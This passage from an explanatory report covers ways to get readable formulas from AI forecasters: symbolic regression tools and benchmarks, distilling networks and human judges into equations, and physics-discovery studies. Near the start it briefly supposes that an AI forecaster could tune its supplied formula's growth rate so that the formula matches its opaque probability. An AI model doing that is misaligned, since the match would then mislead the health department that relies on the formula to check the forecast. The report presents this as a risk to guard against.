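Breiman recommended getting the most accurate prediction first and then trying to understand it. This suggests a compromise for AI forecasters, which would give their best probability and supply an explicit model beside it.

Suppose an AI puts the chance of more than 1,000 weekly flu admissions at 0.70, but the growth formula it provides, with weekly growth set at 5%, gives 0.42. The health department then knows that something outside the formula accounts for a large part of the forecast. It can ask what that is and perhaps add it as an input.

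Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards still applies, because the AI didn't use the formula to reach 0.70. The AI could also choose whatever growth rate makes the formula return 0.70, and then their agreement would mean nothing. It is safer to treat the formula as a second forecaster, fix its rules in advance and score it on other weeks and states. If its Brier score is worse by 0.01 or less, the department may need more than a thousand forecasts to notice. If nobody can detect a loss of accuracy, the main argument for relying on the opaque forecast is weak.

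The compromise of filing a formula next to the probability may not give people everything they got from making forecasts themselves. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast with asking it for an essay, because in both cases the user skips the thinking. He cites research by Tetlock and two colleagues which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization. People might recover some of these benefits by arguing over the formula's inputs, but probably not by just filing it.

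### What divides the two sides

Both sides would presumably take a readable model that cost nothing and predicted just as well. Their disagreement depends largely on four questions:

- **Can AI produce explicit models that predict well?** It might manage this for epidemics and fail for elections, in which case a general requirement would make little sense.
- **Do the models work on new cases?** If each one needs rebuilding for the next question, Gooen is right that there's no reason to store them.
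- **Can people find the errors in them?** A formula that reviewers approve without noticing a bad assumption offers little more protection than a bare probability.
- **How much accuracy do they give up?** London's argument is strong if the loss is large, and Rudin's is strong if it is too small to measure.

Even with all four answers, people could disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a checkable model when a single error might be catastrophic.

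## Finding formulas in data with symbolic regression

The most direct way to get an explicit model from a computer is to have it search for a formula that fits the data. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer only finds the constants. In *symbolic regression*, the computer also searches for the form. In an example from *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022), a program given a table of planets' masses, distances and gravitational forces would ideally rediscover Newton's law of gravitation, F = G × m₁m₂/r².

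Anyone can apply a formula from symbolic regression to new data, and people can read it if it is short. It is much harder to find one that stays accurate on data unlike the data it came from.

### How the search works

Programs usually store a formula as a tree. In A × g + c, the plus sign is at the top, with the multiplication on one branch and c on the other. The multiplication has its own branches for A and g. This tree contains five symbols, so its complexity is 5.

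Many programs then use *genetic programming*, a method that imitates evolution and that the computer scientist John Koza pioneered:

1. The program writes a set of random formulas.
2. It alters some of them. A mutation might turn A × g + c into A × g − c. Recombination moves a branch from one formula to another, so A × g + c and A / (g + 2) might produce A × (g + 2) + c.
3. It measures how far each formula's outputs are from the data.
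4. It keeps accurate formulas more often than inaccurate ones, then goes back to step 2.

PySR is a widely used open-source program of this kind. According to PySR's *API Reference*, it maintains 31 populations of 27 formulas by default. To pick a formula to alter, it draws 15 from a population and takes the best of them about 98% of the time. About 3% of the alterations are recombinations, and the rest are mutations. The populations occasionally exchange formulas but otherwise evolve separately, which makes it harder for one early successful formula to dominate the search.

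Random changes could take a long time to find the right constants. If the best formula is 0.97 × A × g, then 5 × A × g has the right form, but its error is so large that the program might discard it before the 5 becomes 0.97. So PySR regularly runs a standard numerical optimizer, which adjusts a formula's constants to reduce the error without changing its form.

Two searches of the same data can produce different formulas. To reproduce a search exactly, a user has to turn off parallel processing and fix the random seed. But once a formula is found, it gives everyone the same output for the same inputs.

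### Choosing among the best formulas

Longer formulas can usually fit the data more closely, so PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, up to a default limit of 30 symbols. The user then picks one of these formulas or has PySR select one.

Suppose a health department wants to predict next week's flu admissions from this week's admissions A, the weekly growth factor g and the temperature. The table shows three formulas PySR might list, with invented numbers. Admissions are in hundreds, and the error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual admissions. Errors of 4.0, 0.40 and 0.36 therefore mean typical misses of about 200, 63 and 60 patients.

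| Formula | Complexity | Error | Drop in log error per extra symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 × A | 3 | 4.0 | – |
| 0.97 × A × g | 5 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 0.97 × A × g − 0.04 × temperature + 0.2 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.018 |

PySR calls the last column the score. For the middle formula it is (ln 4.0 − ln 0.40) / (5 − 3) ≈ 1.15, so each extra symbol cut the error by about 68%. For the longest formula it is (ln 0.40 − ln 0.36) / (11 − 5) ≈ 0.018, a cut of less than 2% per symbol. By default, PySR rules out every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest on the list, then picks the one with the highest score among the rest. The limit here is 1.5 × 0.36 = 0.54, so PySR rules out 1.02 × A and picks 0.97 × A × g.

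The factor of 1.5 is only a convention, and it can change the result. If the longest formula had an error of 0.25, the limit would be 0.375. PySR would then reject the middle formula and choose the longest, despite its score of only 0.078. Users can also set PySR to choose purely by accuracy or purely by score. PySR prints the whole list, so an epidemiologist who knows that cold weather matters can keep the temperature term anyway.

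### Why nobody can search every formula

The number of possible formulas grows extremely fast with length. With four arithmetic operators, three variables and a placeholder for constants, there are 2,048 ways to write a formula with five symbols, about 176 million with eleven and about 8 × 10²³ with 29. Many are equivalent, like A × g and g × A, but far too many remain to try them all.

Virgolin and Pissis proved that no shortcut for finding formulas is likely to work in every case. Their proof uses a puzzle that asks whether a set of numbers, each usable more than once, can add up to a given total. For example, unlimited coins worth 6, 10 and 15 can make exactly 31, using one of each, but no combination makes 29. When there are many different coins with large values, no known method always answers such questions quickly.

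The puzzle becomes a symbolic regression problem with a single row of data, where the inputs are 6, 10 and 15 and the output is the total. If addition is the only operator, a formula can fit this row perfectly only when the coins can make that total. For 31, the formula is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. A fast method for every symbolic regression problem would therefore solve every coin puzzle quickly too. Allowing constants doesn't make the problem easier, because a second row of zeros forces any added constant to be zero.

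Symbolic regression is therefore *NP-hard*, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that most experts believe have none. The proof is about the worst case, and PySR often finds good formulas in practice. But a failed search doesn't show that no accurate formula exists. Methods that guarantee the best answer do so only within a small subset of the possible formulas. Other researchers try to make the search easier by training a neural network first and extracting formulas from it.

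### Different formulas can fit the same data

A search can also find too many formulas that fit the data well. Suppose weekly flu admissions over the last five weeks were 533, 586, 645, 710 and 780. The table compares three curves that fit these figures, where t is the number of weeks from now.

| Formula | Largest miss so far | In 4 weeks | In 10 weeks | In 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 × 1.1ᵗ | 1 | 1,142 | 2,020 | 5,250 |
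| 774 + 61.8t | 6 | 1,020 | 1,390 | 2,010 |
| 1,500 / (1 + 0.923e^(−0.169t)) | 9 | 1,020 | 1,280 | 1,450 |

Even if nothing about the epidemic changed, chance would typically move a weekly count of 700 up or down by about 26, so misses of 1, 6 and 9 patients can't show which curve is right. The choice of curve still affects the forecast. With the same typical error as before, the chance of more than 1,000 admissions in four weeks is 0.70 on the exponential curve and 0.53 on the other two. By week 20, the highest forecast is more than three times the lowest.

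These three curves form a small Rashomon set, in Rudin's term. All are readable, but a reader still needs some knowledge of epidemics to choose among them.

Noise can make a wrong formula look better than the right one. The correct formula always leaves some error because it can't predict random variation, but a longer formula can reduce that error by fitting the noise. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, call this the "pseudo-equation trap". They tested several programs on simulated bacterial growth and measured squared error relative to the natural spread of the outcomes, so that always guessing the average scores about 1. GP-GOMEA, a well-known program, had an error of 0.37 under conditions like those in its training data and 45 outside that range.

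This is a concern for forecasters because they often have to predict under new conditions. A formula fitted only to data from mild flu seasons may fail in a severe one.

Xiao and colleagues try to avoid the trap by adding scientific constraints. They use a language model to propose constraints that any correct formula must satisfy, such as bacteria growing poorly at extreme temperatures. Human experts check the proposals, and the language model turns the approved ones into short programs that test each candidate formula. The penalty for violating a constraint starts small and grows as the search goes on. On the bacteria problem, this system had lower errors outside the training range than any of the methods they compared it with.

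An epidemiologist could similarly accept only formulas in which admissions stop growing once most people have had the flu. That would rule out the exponential curve and the straight line but still allow curves that level off at 1,500 or 3,000.

### What language models add

PySR normally uses no knowledge of the subject. It would search the same way if the columns of the flu table had labels from a chemistry experiment. A language model has been trained on text about epidemics and chemistry, and can suggest forms that make sense for each.

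*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between a language model and a numerical optimizer. The language model reads a short description of the problem and writes formula *skeletons*, small Python programs with placeholders for the constants. The optimizer then fits the constants to the data. The system stores the skeletons that do well and puts two of them in the next prompt as examples for the language model to improve on. It asks for four new skeletons at a time and repeats this about 2,500 times, while the older search programs in the comparison ran for more than two million iterations.

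The division of work was essential. On a simulated oscillator (a system that swings back and forth, like a spring), LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.0000002, but the error rose to 0.38 when the language model had to write the constants itself. Removing the description of the problem also made the results considerably worse.

LLM-SR did especially well outside the training range. On bacterial growth, PySR had an error of 0.038 within the range and 1.01 outside it, so its formula was useless under new conditions. LLM-SR, using the language model Mixtral, had errors of 0.0026 and 0.0037. Biologists commonly write the growth rate as a product of separate effects for population, food, temperature and acidity. Shojaee and colleagues invented new formulas for the effects of temperature and acidity when they simulated the data, but they kept this structure, which gave a large advantage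 to a language model that knew it.

The study's only real measurements came from stretching aluminum at different temperatures. A language model has no accepted equation to recall here, and LLM-SR's advantage was much smaller. Its error outside the training range was 0.052 with GPT-3.5 and 0.095 with Mixtral, compared with 0.13 for PySR.

Some of LLM-SR's other leads over older programs may depend on how the researchers set those programs up. In the original study, PySR had an error of 0.31 on one of the oscillators outside the range of the training data. When Xiao and colleagues tested the same kind of problem, PySR's error was 0.00003, well below LLM-SR's 0.011. But on bacterial growth, LLM-SR's error was much lower, at 0.022 against PySR's 0.71.

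*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Saveliev, Holt and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more detailed feedback. Its system builds each formula as a weighted sum of terms. After fitting the weights, it sets one weight at a time to zero and measures how much the error rises on separate data. It keeps the six terms that matter most and gives the language model a list of the ones it dropped. In the flu formula above, this test would show whether the temperature term was worth keeping.

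Saveliev and colleagues applied the system to genomic data, and one of its formulas suggested a previously unknown link between chemical marks on DNA and the pausing of an enzyme that reads genes. A laboratory experiment then supported the hypothesis, which is stronger evidence than a good fit because the experiment produced new data.

### LLM-SRBench and the problem of memory

Language models are also trained on physics textbooks, which makes their ability to discover formulas hard to test. For years, researchers tested symbolic regression on about 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. LLM-SR reached low errors on these problems in fewer than 20 rounds, which suggests that its language model had memorized the equations. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that strong results on such older benchmarks may partly reflect memorization.

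Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore built *LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark of 239 problems that are harder to answer from memory. In 111 of them, called Transform, they rearranged Feynman's equations to solve for a different variable. With Newton's law, for example, a program might need to find the distance from the force, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). They left out any equation that a language model could write down without seeing the data. The other 128 problems, called Synth, combine familiar terms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science with invented ones. A chemical reaction rate might include the standard term −kA² and an unfamiliar one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

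The main measure is *symbolic accuracy*, the share of problems in which a system finds the right form of the formula, regardless of its constants. GPT-4o judged whether two formulas matched, and it agreed with human judges on 94.6% of a sample. In 2025, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini had the best result on Transform, 31.5%. On Synth, the best system found the right form in about 14% of problems across all four fields. The paper gives 28.1% as the best Synth result, but in its detailed results that figure is for materials science alone.

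Another system, LaSR, often found formulas that fit the data well but had the wrong form. Its formulas were within 10% of the correct value at every test point on half of the Transform problems, but it found the right form on only 6% of all Transform problems. A forecaster could use many of the wrong formulas within the tested range without noticing, but the form matters more outside that range. On the Synth problems, systems that found the right form more often also tended to be more accurate on data outside the training range, although every system did worse there than inside it.

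The benchmark reduces the role of memory but does not remove it. *A-SR* (2026) points out that rearranged equations can keep recognizable pieces and that the problem descriptions still give useful hints.

Memorization also may not explain the whole gap between the Feynman problems and the rearranged ones. Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) ran PySR on both sets in *SymbolicLM*. It found formulas within the allowed error for 64% of the original equations but only 34% of the rearranged ones. PySR doesn't use a language model that could have memorized the equations, so the rearranged ones must also be harder for some other reason.

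Progress is hard to judge from the 2026 results because researchers have used different measures and settings. Yao and colleagues report 41.4% on Transform for their own system, but that is the share of formulas within an error tolerance, so it isn't comparable with the 31.5% for symbolic accuracy. LaSR had already reached about 50% on a similar measure in 2025. Yao and colleagues' version of LLM-SR scored 33.3%, but they limited it to 32 formulas per problem, whereas the original tests allowed 1,000 calls to the language model.

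*The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)*, a review from August, calls equation discovery by language models "far from solved". That was a fair reading of these results, but none come from the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Training models to write formulas

A general-purpose language model isn't very good at reading a formula directly from a table of numbers. On Yao and colleagues' own test set, GPT-5.5 found a formula within the allowed error for 34% of problems, while PySR did so for 51%. One response is to train a model specifically for the task.

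Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor*, generated about 148,000 artificial equations to finetune a language model for symbolic regression. No equation form appeared in both the training and test sets, so a model couldn't succeed by learning a form and changing its constants. They first trained the model on examples with known answers, then rewarded it for writing valid formulas, fitting the data and getting the form right, with partial credit for forms that were close.

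SymbolicLM, from some of the same researchers, uses 160,000 equations whose variables stand for physical quantities. The model first learns from examples and then practices with rewards, where a formula that adds a length to a time earns no reward. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, scored 1% on the test set before training, 44% after learning from examples, 46% after practice and 55% when it could also revise its formulas several times.

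The physical information made little difference. Without it, the model that had learned from examples still scored 43%. The final lead over PySR was only about four percentage points on this test set and less than one point on the Feynman equations.

Trained systems may struggle with data unlike their training data. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-trained Symbolic Regression* (Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems built on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The researchers gave each system 255 data points from each of 144 known formulas. Some inputs were in the same range as the system's training data, and others were completely outside it.

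PySR, which needs no training, recovered just over 45% of the formulas wherever the data came from. The best trained system, NeSymReS, recovered 31% within its training range and fewer outside it. Two others recovered almost none even within their training range, although one of them, E2E, often fitted the data well. Voigt and colleagues show how E2E went wrong on F = qE, the law for the force on an electric charge. E2E returned 0.998qE within its training range and 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E outside it. The second formula is nearly right close to the data but includes two terms that don't belong.

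These systems were much smaller than today's language models, so their results may not carry over to SymbolicLM. But Hua and colleagues set the scale of the inputs in their training data at 10, which raises a similar concern. They suggest converting real data to that scale first and converting the formula back afterwards.

For now, a language model is probably more useful running a search program than replacing it. PySR now comes with instructions for AI agents. An agent could use its knowledge of epidemics to choose the variables and suggest starting formulas, let PySR search, and check whether the best candidates make scientific sense.

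### From known equations to real forecasts

None of the benchmarks described here tests forecasts of the future. Most generate data from a known equation and check whether a program can recover that equation or predict more data from it. The aluminum test uses real measurements and holds some back, but aluminum behaves the same way from one year to the next.

Strains, vaccines and people's behavior change, so there may be no short formula that describes flu admissions accurately for several years. Recovery benchmarks test whether a program can find a known formula, so they can't show what it does when no such formula exists. It might find a rough formula that is still useful, or one that looks precise but fails the next winter.

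A fair test would fix the formula in September, use only the data available each week, and compare its forecasts for the whole winter with those of an opaque model. It would also need to score probabilities or ranges, as the weighted interval score does, whereas most of the studies above score only single-number forecasts. PySR can already produce ranges, because users can change the error it minimizes. They can set it to look for a formula that admissions should exceed only 10% of the time, then for another that admissions should exceed 90% of the time. Together, the two formulas give an 80% interval that anyone can recalculate.

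Such a test could also measure reusability. PySR can search for one form that fits several groups of data, such as states, while letting some constants vary between groups. The department could find a form using 40 states, then refit only those constants for the other ten. If it also predicted well there, the department would have good evidence that the form's fit to the first 40 was not a coincidence.

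Like Rudin's short scoring models, though, symbolic regression needs a table of past cases, so it can't help with most one-off questions.

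## Distilling a trained predictor into equations

A trained predictor can supply its own table of cases for symbolic regression, because it gives an answer for any case described to it, including imaginary ones. A health department could describe 2,000 imaginary flu weeks to an AI forecaster, record its forecasts, and look for a formula that reproduces them. Fitting a simpler model to the outputs or internal parts of a more complex one is called *distillation*. How useful the formula is depends mostly on what the predictor has learned.

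### Outputs or internal parts

Fitting a simpler model to a predictor's outputs doesn't require access to the predictor's workings. The simpler model, often called a *surrogate*, can be a formula, a decision tree or a list of rules. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares several ways to get a single tree from a random forest, including fitting a new tree to the forest's predictions and picking the existing tree that best represents the forest.

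*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest into a single decision tree that always gives the same predictions. But even the smallest such tree may be too large for anyone to read.

If a neural network works in stages, researchers can fit a formula to each stage and then join them. Fitting formulas to a network's internal parts requires access to the network itself, which companies that sell AI forecasts rarely give.

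Rudin's objection to surrogates is weaker if the department uses the distilled formula itself to make its forecasts. The formula may still disagree with the AI, but the department can measure how often it is wrong by comparing its forecasts with real outcomes.

### A good copy of a bad forecaster

A distilled model can have high fidelity to its source and still predict real outcomes poorly. The table shows invented forecasts of whether flu admissions will exceed 1,000 in four states.

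| State | AI | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Above 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Yes |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | No |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 | Yes |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | No |
| Average gap from the AI | – | 0.025 | 0.25 | |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.11 | |

Formula 1 reproduces the AI's predictions very closely and, like the AI, does worse than answering 0.5 every time. Formula 2's predictions are much more accurate than Formula 1's, even though they match the AI's poorly.

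*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) recounts a similar case with corn, in which experts rated 500 ears and a researcher named Hughes fitted a formula to a typical expert's ratings. The formula matched the ratings closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The formula also revealed that this was because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear.

### Formulas fitted to human judges

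Psychologists distilled human judgment into equations long before anyone distilled neural networks. The best-known study, Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), used ratings of 861 psychiatric patients by 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, and judged how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' true diagnoses.

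The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. The improvement was small, but 86% of the formulas beat the psychologist they came from. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat their psychologist.

Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may give the same scores a different rating on another day, and this random variation can only reduce accuracy. A formula always gives the same rating. But it also drops any real insight that a weighted sum can't express. An equation from earlier research on judgment separates these effects:

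judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G·Rₑ

Accuracy here means correlation with the true diagnosis. Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores (0.46 in Goldberg's data). Rₛ, or fidelity, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula's (0.77). G is the correlation between the formula's ratings and those of the best weighted sum (0.68). C measures the extent to which the judge is right to depart from the formula (0.08).

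Replacing the typical psychologist with a formula gains G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) ≈ 0.07 from consistency but loses the C term, about 0.05, so the net gain is small.

The equation also shows that copying fails when a judge often has good reasons to depart from the formula, because C is then large and the formula loses more than it gains. Copying also gains little when the judge is already consistent. For example, averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings removed most of the random variation, and the average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to it.

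Copying a judge also does harm when the judge treats evidence for an outcome as evidence against it, because G is then negative and the copy is wrong more consistently than the judge. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this pattern when it fitted weighted sums to language models' judgments of short chats. G was between −0.49 and −0.61 for most of the models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This shows that a copy of a language model can be worse than no model, although the judgments weren't forecasts.

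### Does the formula capture expertise?

A test described in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) casts doubt on the idea that Goldberg's formulas worked by extracting the psychologists' knowledge and leaving out their inconsistency. Dawes and a colleague compared formulas fitted to judges with formulas whose weights were random, except that each variable counted in the right direction. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

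| What people predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a hidden rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

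The fitted formulas beat the judges every time, but formulas with random weights did about as well, and formulas with equal weights did better. So the judges' particular weights added little. Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing variables and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome, but bad at combining them.

He knew of only one published study in which copying had failed. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers predicted correctly for 74% of the firms, and their formulas for 72%. Many of the ratios had extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled them and reanalyzed the data, 72% of the formulas beat their officers. The outcomes of 80% of the firms could be predicted correctly using only the ratio of assets to liabilities.

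Anyone who distills an AI forecaster into a formula should therefore also compare the formula with equal weights on the same inputs. If equal weights predict just as well, the formula's success is weak evidence of what the AI has learned.

### Reading formulas out of a graph network

A formula fitted to a predictor's outputs has to describe the whole calculation at once. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) instead designed a network whose parts they could describe one at a time.

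They used a *graph network*, which treats a system as objects with links between them. For each pair of linked objects, one part of the network computes a list of numbers called a *message*. The network adds up the messages that reach each object, and another part turns the total into a prediction, such as the object's acceleration. Newtonian physics has the same structure. The forces on a planet add up, and dividing the total by the planet's mass gives its acceleration.

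This design does not guarantee that the messages will be forces. When each message had 100 numbers and no restrictions, the messages bore almost no relation to the true forces in simulations of particles. The best fit had an R² of 0.036, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Among other restrictions, the researchers then tried limiting each message to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulated space. They also tried keeping all 100 but penalizing the network for using them, which pushed most of them towards zero. In the simulations of gravity and springs, both of these restrictions raised R² to at least 0.977. With electric charges, the limit on length worked, but the penalty left R² below 0.01.

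Next, they recorded the most important number in each message and used a symbolic regression program to find a formula for it. In one three-dimensional simulation where gravity weakens with the square of distance, the program returned

message ≈ (0.021 Δx − 0.077 Δy) · m₂ / r³

Here Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles along x and y, r is the total distance, and m₂ is the mass of one of them. Δx/r³ is the x component of an inverse-square force, so the message is Newton's law in rotated coordinates. The method failed in some other cases, especially when the messages weren't compact.

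Working in stages also makes the search much shorter. If two stages have a billion candidate formulas each, searching for both at once covers 10¹⁸ combinations, while fitting them separately covers two billion formulas.

### The dark-matter formula

In these simulations, the researchers already knew the right answer. They also tried a problem with no known formula, using a simulation of the universe in which dark matter gathers into clumps called halos. The task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around each of 215,854 halos is. Only one number in the messages turned out to matter, and the resulting formula was

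δ ≈ C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

δ is the excess density, M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of each neighbor, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. Heavy neighbors that are close by count most. The formula's average error was 0.0882, against 0.121 for a simpler one that scientists had designed by hand.

Cranmer and colleagues then removed the halos with δ above 1, about a fifth of the total, and repeated the whole procedure. They got a formula of the same form, refitted its constants on the remaining halos, and tested both the formula and the network on the removed ones.

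| Average error | Halos used in training | Halos left out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on halos like those in the training data, but 37% lower on the densest halos. A formula that reproduced the network's predictions exactly would have had the network's larger error on the densest halos.

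This is one test on one simulation. The researchers fitted the formula's final constants to the simulation data, so it isn't purely a copy of the network. The network supplied the form, which symbolic regression might not have found by itself with an average of 71 neighbors per halo.

### Orbits and clouds

Two years later, some of the same researchers tried the method on real measurements. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network also had to learn the masses of these 31 bodies from the data. PySR searched more than 100 million formulas for the force between two bodies and gave its highest score to Newton's law of gravitation.

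The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

However, the researchers built into the network the rules that force equals mass times acceleration and that every force has an equal and opposite reaction. They say they couldn't have recovered the law without assumptions like these. Epidemiologists could build in similar rules, such as that nobody can be both susceptible and infected, but it is hard to think of equivalents for most political questions.

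If symbolic regression can handle the original data, a network may be unnecessary. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes 50 to 100 km wide, so they need a rule for how much of each box is cloudy. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2023) fitted formulas directly to the output of a much more detailed simulation. The best formula had 11 adjustable constants and an R² of 0.94, comparable to neural networks. After the researchers adjusted each method to a separate dataset that draws on real observations, the formula outperformed all the other methods on it. This isn't strictly distillation, but it is a useful comparison, because a distilled formula should beat one fitted directly to the data, or at least be much easier to find.

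### When the network hasn't learned the law

Successes like Newton's law don't show that every accurate predictor has a law inside it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for one in a transformer with no built-in physics. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions, and it predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999.

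They then gave it some further training so that it would output the gravitational force on a planet, and used PySR to find a formula for its answers. If the transformer had been using something like Newton's law to predict orbits, it should have learned forces easily. Instead, PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. According to one, the force depended only on the planet's mass:

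F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

The researchers also made predictions with a simple method that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples, so the search did not cause the earlier failure.

A second experiment, with the board game Othello, suggests that such networks instead keep enough information to predict the next move and lose some of the rest. The researchers trained networks on lists of moves and then had one reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but in a way that left the same legal moves available.

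Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the orbit transformer received its data. Each coordinate was encoded as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so the transformer had to learn from examples which positions were close together. Liu's team represented coordinates as ordinary numbers, used a simpler set of orbits, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use.

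With only the last two positions as input, the transformer's internal activity encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, it encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The 100-position version had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits instead of Newton's explanation. It also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen it.

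The researchers got these results by looking for quantities they already knew about. Liu and colleagues didn't extract a formula, and they call extracting one automatically an open challenge.

Distillation can therefore find a law only if the network has learned one, and accurate predictions don't show that it has. A network trained on hospital admissions might only match this winter's curve to similar past winters. A formula distilled from that network could forecast an ordinary winter well. But it would have no equivalent of β, which measures how readily an infection spreads, so the department couldn't use it to estimate the effect of closing schools.

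### Distilling a language-model forecaster

Language models can fail to use Newton's law even though it appears many times in their training data. In a small extra test, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying what the force values represented. The models had to predict the force at the other 440 times, and most of their predictions were poor. Much stronger models have come out since, and some might recognize the pattern.

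The closest work to distilling a language-model forecaster is in medicine. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) fits a regression to a language model's predictions of heart disease, using factors such as blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney disease. The regression's weights show how much each factor affects the predictions. The paper also tests how well the regression predicts heart attacks and similar events, using the C-index, which is roughly the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. A good C-index doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities, because doubling every predicted risk would leave the ranking unchanged.

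Other researchers fit weighted sums to language models for different reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), for instance, uses them to check whether a language model weighs evidence the same way as an organization that might use it. No published test appears to distill a language-model forecaster on questions like ForecastBench's and report both fidelity and accuracy.

Like the psychologists in Goldberg's study, language models can be inconsistent, as Murphy's repeated runs showed. A formula would remove that variation, but averaging the runs already removes part of it, just as averaging the psychologists' judgments did. The formula would lose anything the AI learned from the news that its inputs don't capture. That loss is probably small for forecasts of weekly flu admissions and large for forecasts about a company's plans to go public.

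A test on flu would be fairly cheap. The department could fit a formula to the AI's forecasts for its 2,000 imaginary weeks and measure the formula's fidelity on 500 more. It could then compare Brier scores on real weeks for the AI, the distilled formula, an equal-weights formula, and one fitted directly to past outcomes. If the direct formula did best, there would be no reason to distill the AI. The imaginary weeks would have to be realistic, since an AI might respond oddly to combinations of numbers that never occur in reality.

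A more promising approach may be to have the AI supply the inputs and a formula combine them. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features predicted survival. An AI could similarly read the week's reports and score the severity of the flu strain from 1 to 5. Anyone could then check how the formula used the score, though not how the AI arrived at it.

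## Having AI write forecasting programs

A program can express forecasting methods that are hard to fit into a single formula. It can fill in late reports, treat Christmas week differently, simulate thousands of epidemics, or try several methods and keep whichever did best last month. In *program synthesis*, a computer writes such a program, usually by producing many versions and testing them.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026) points out that people can inspect the code and reuse it without paying for more calls to a powerful model. The AI also gets feedback straight away because it can score a program on past data, whereas a forecaster of single events has to wait for the outcome. This approach, like symbolic regression, only works with plenty of past data.

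AI systems were writing forecasting programs before today's language models. In 2019 Feras Saad and colleagues at MIT described a system that wrote short probabilistic programs for time series. It built each program from parts such as a trend, a yearly cycle and random noise, and used Bayes' rule to favor programs that explained the data well without being needlessly long. It could only combine parts that its designers had supplied, whereas a language model can write code for any method that appears in its training data or its prompt.

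### How ERA searches for a program

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), the most prominent system of this kind. *Nature* published the work in 2026. ERA repeats a simple cycle:

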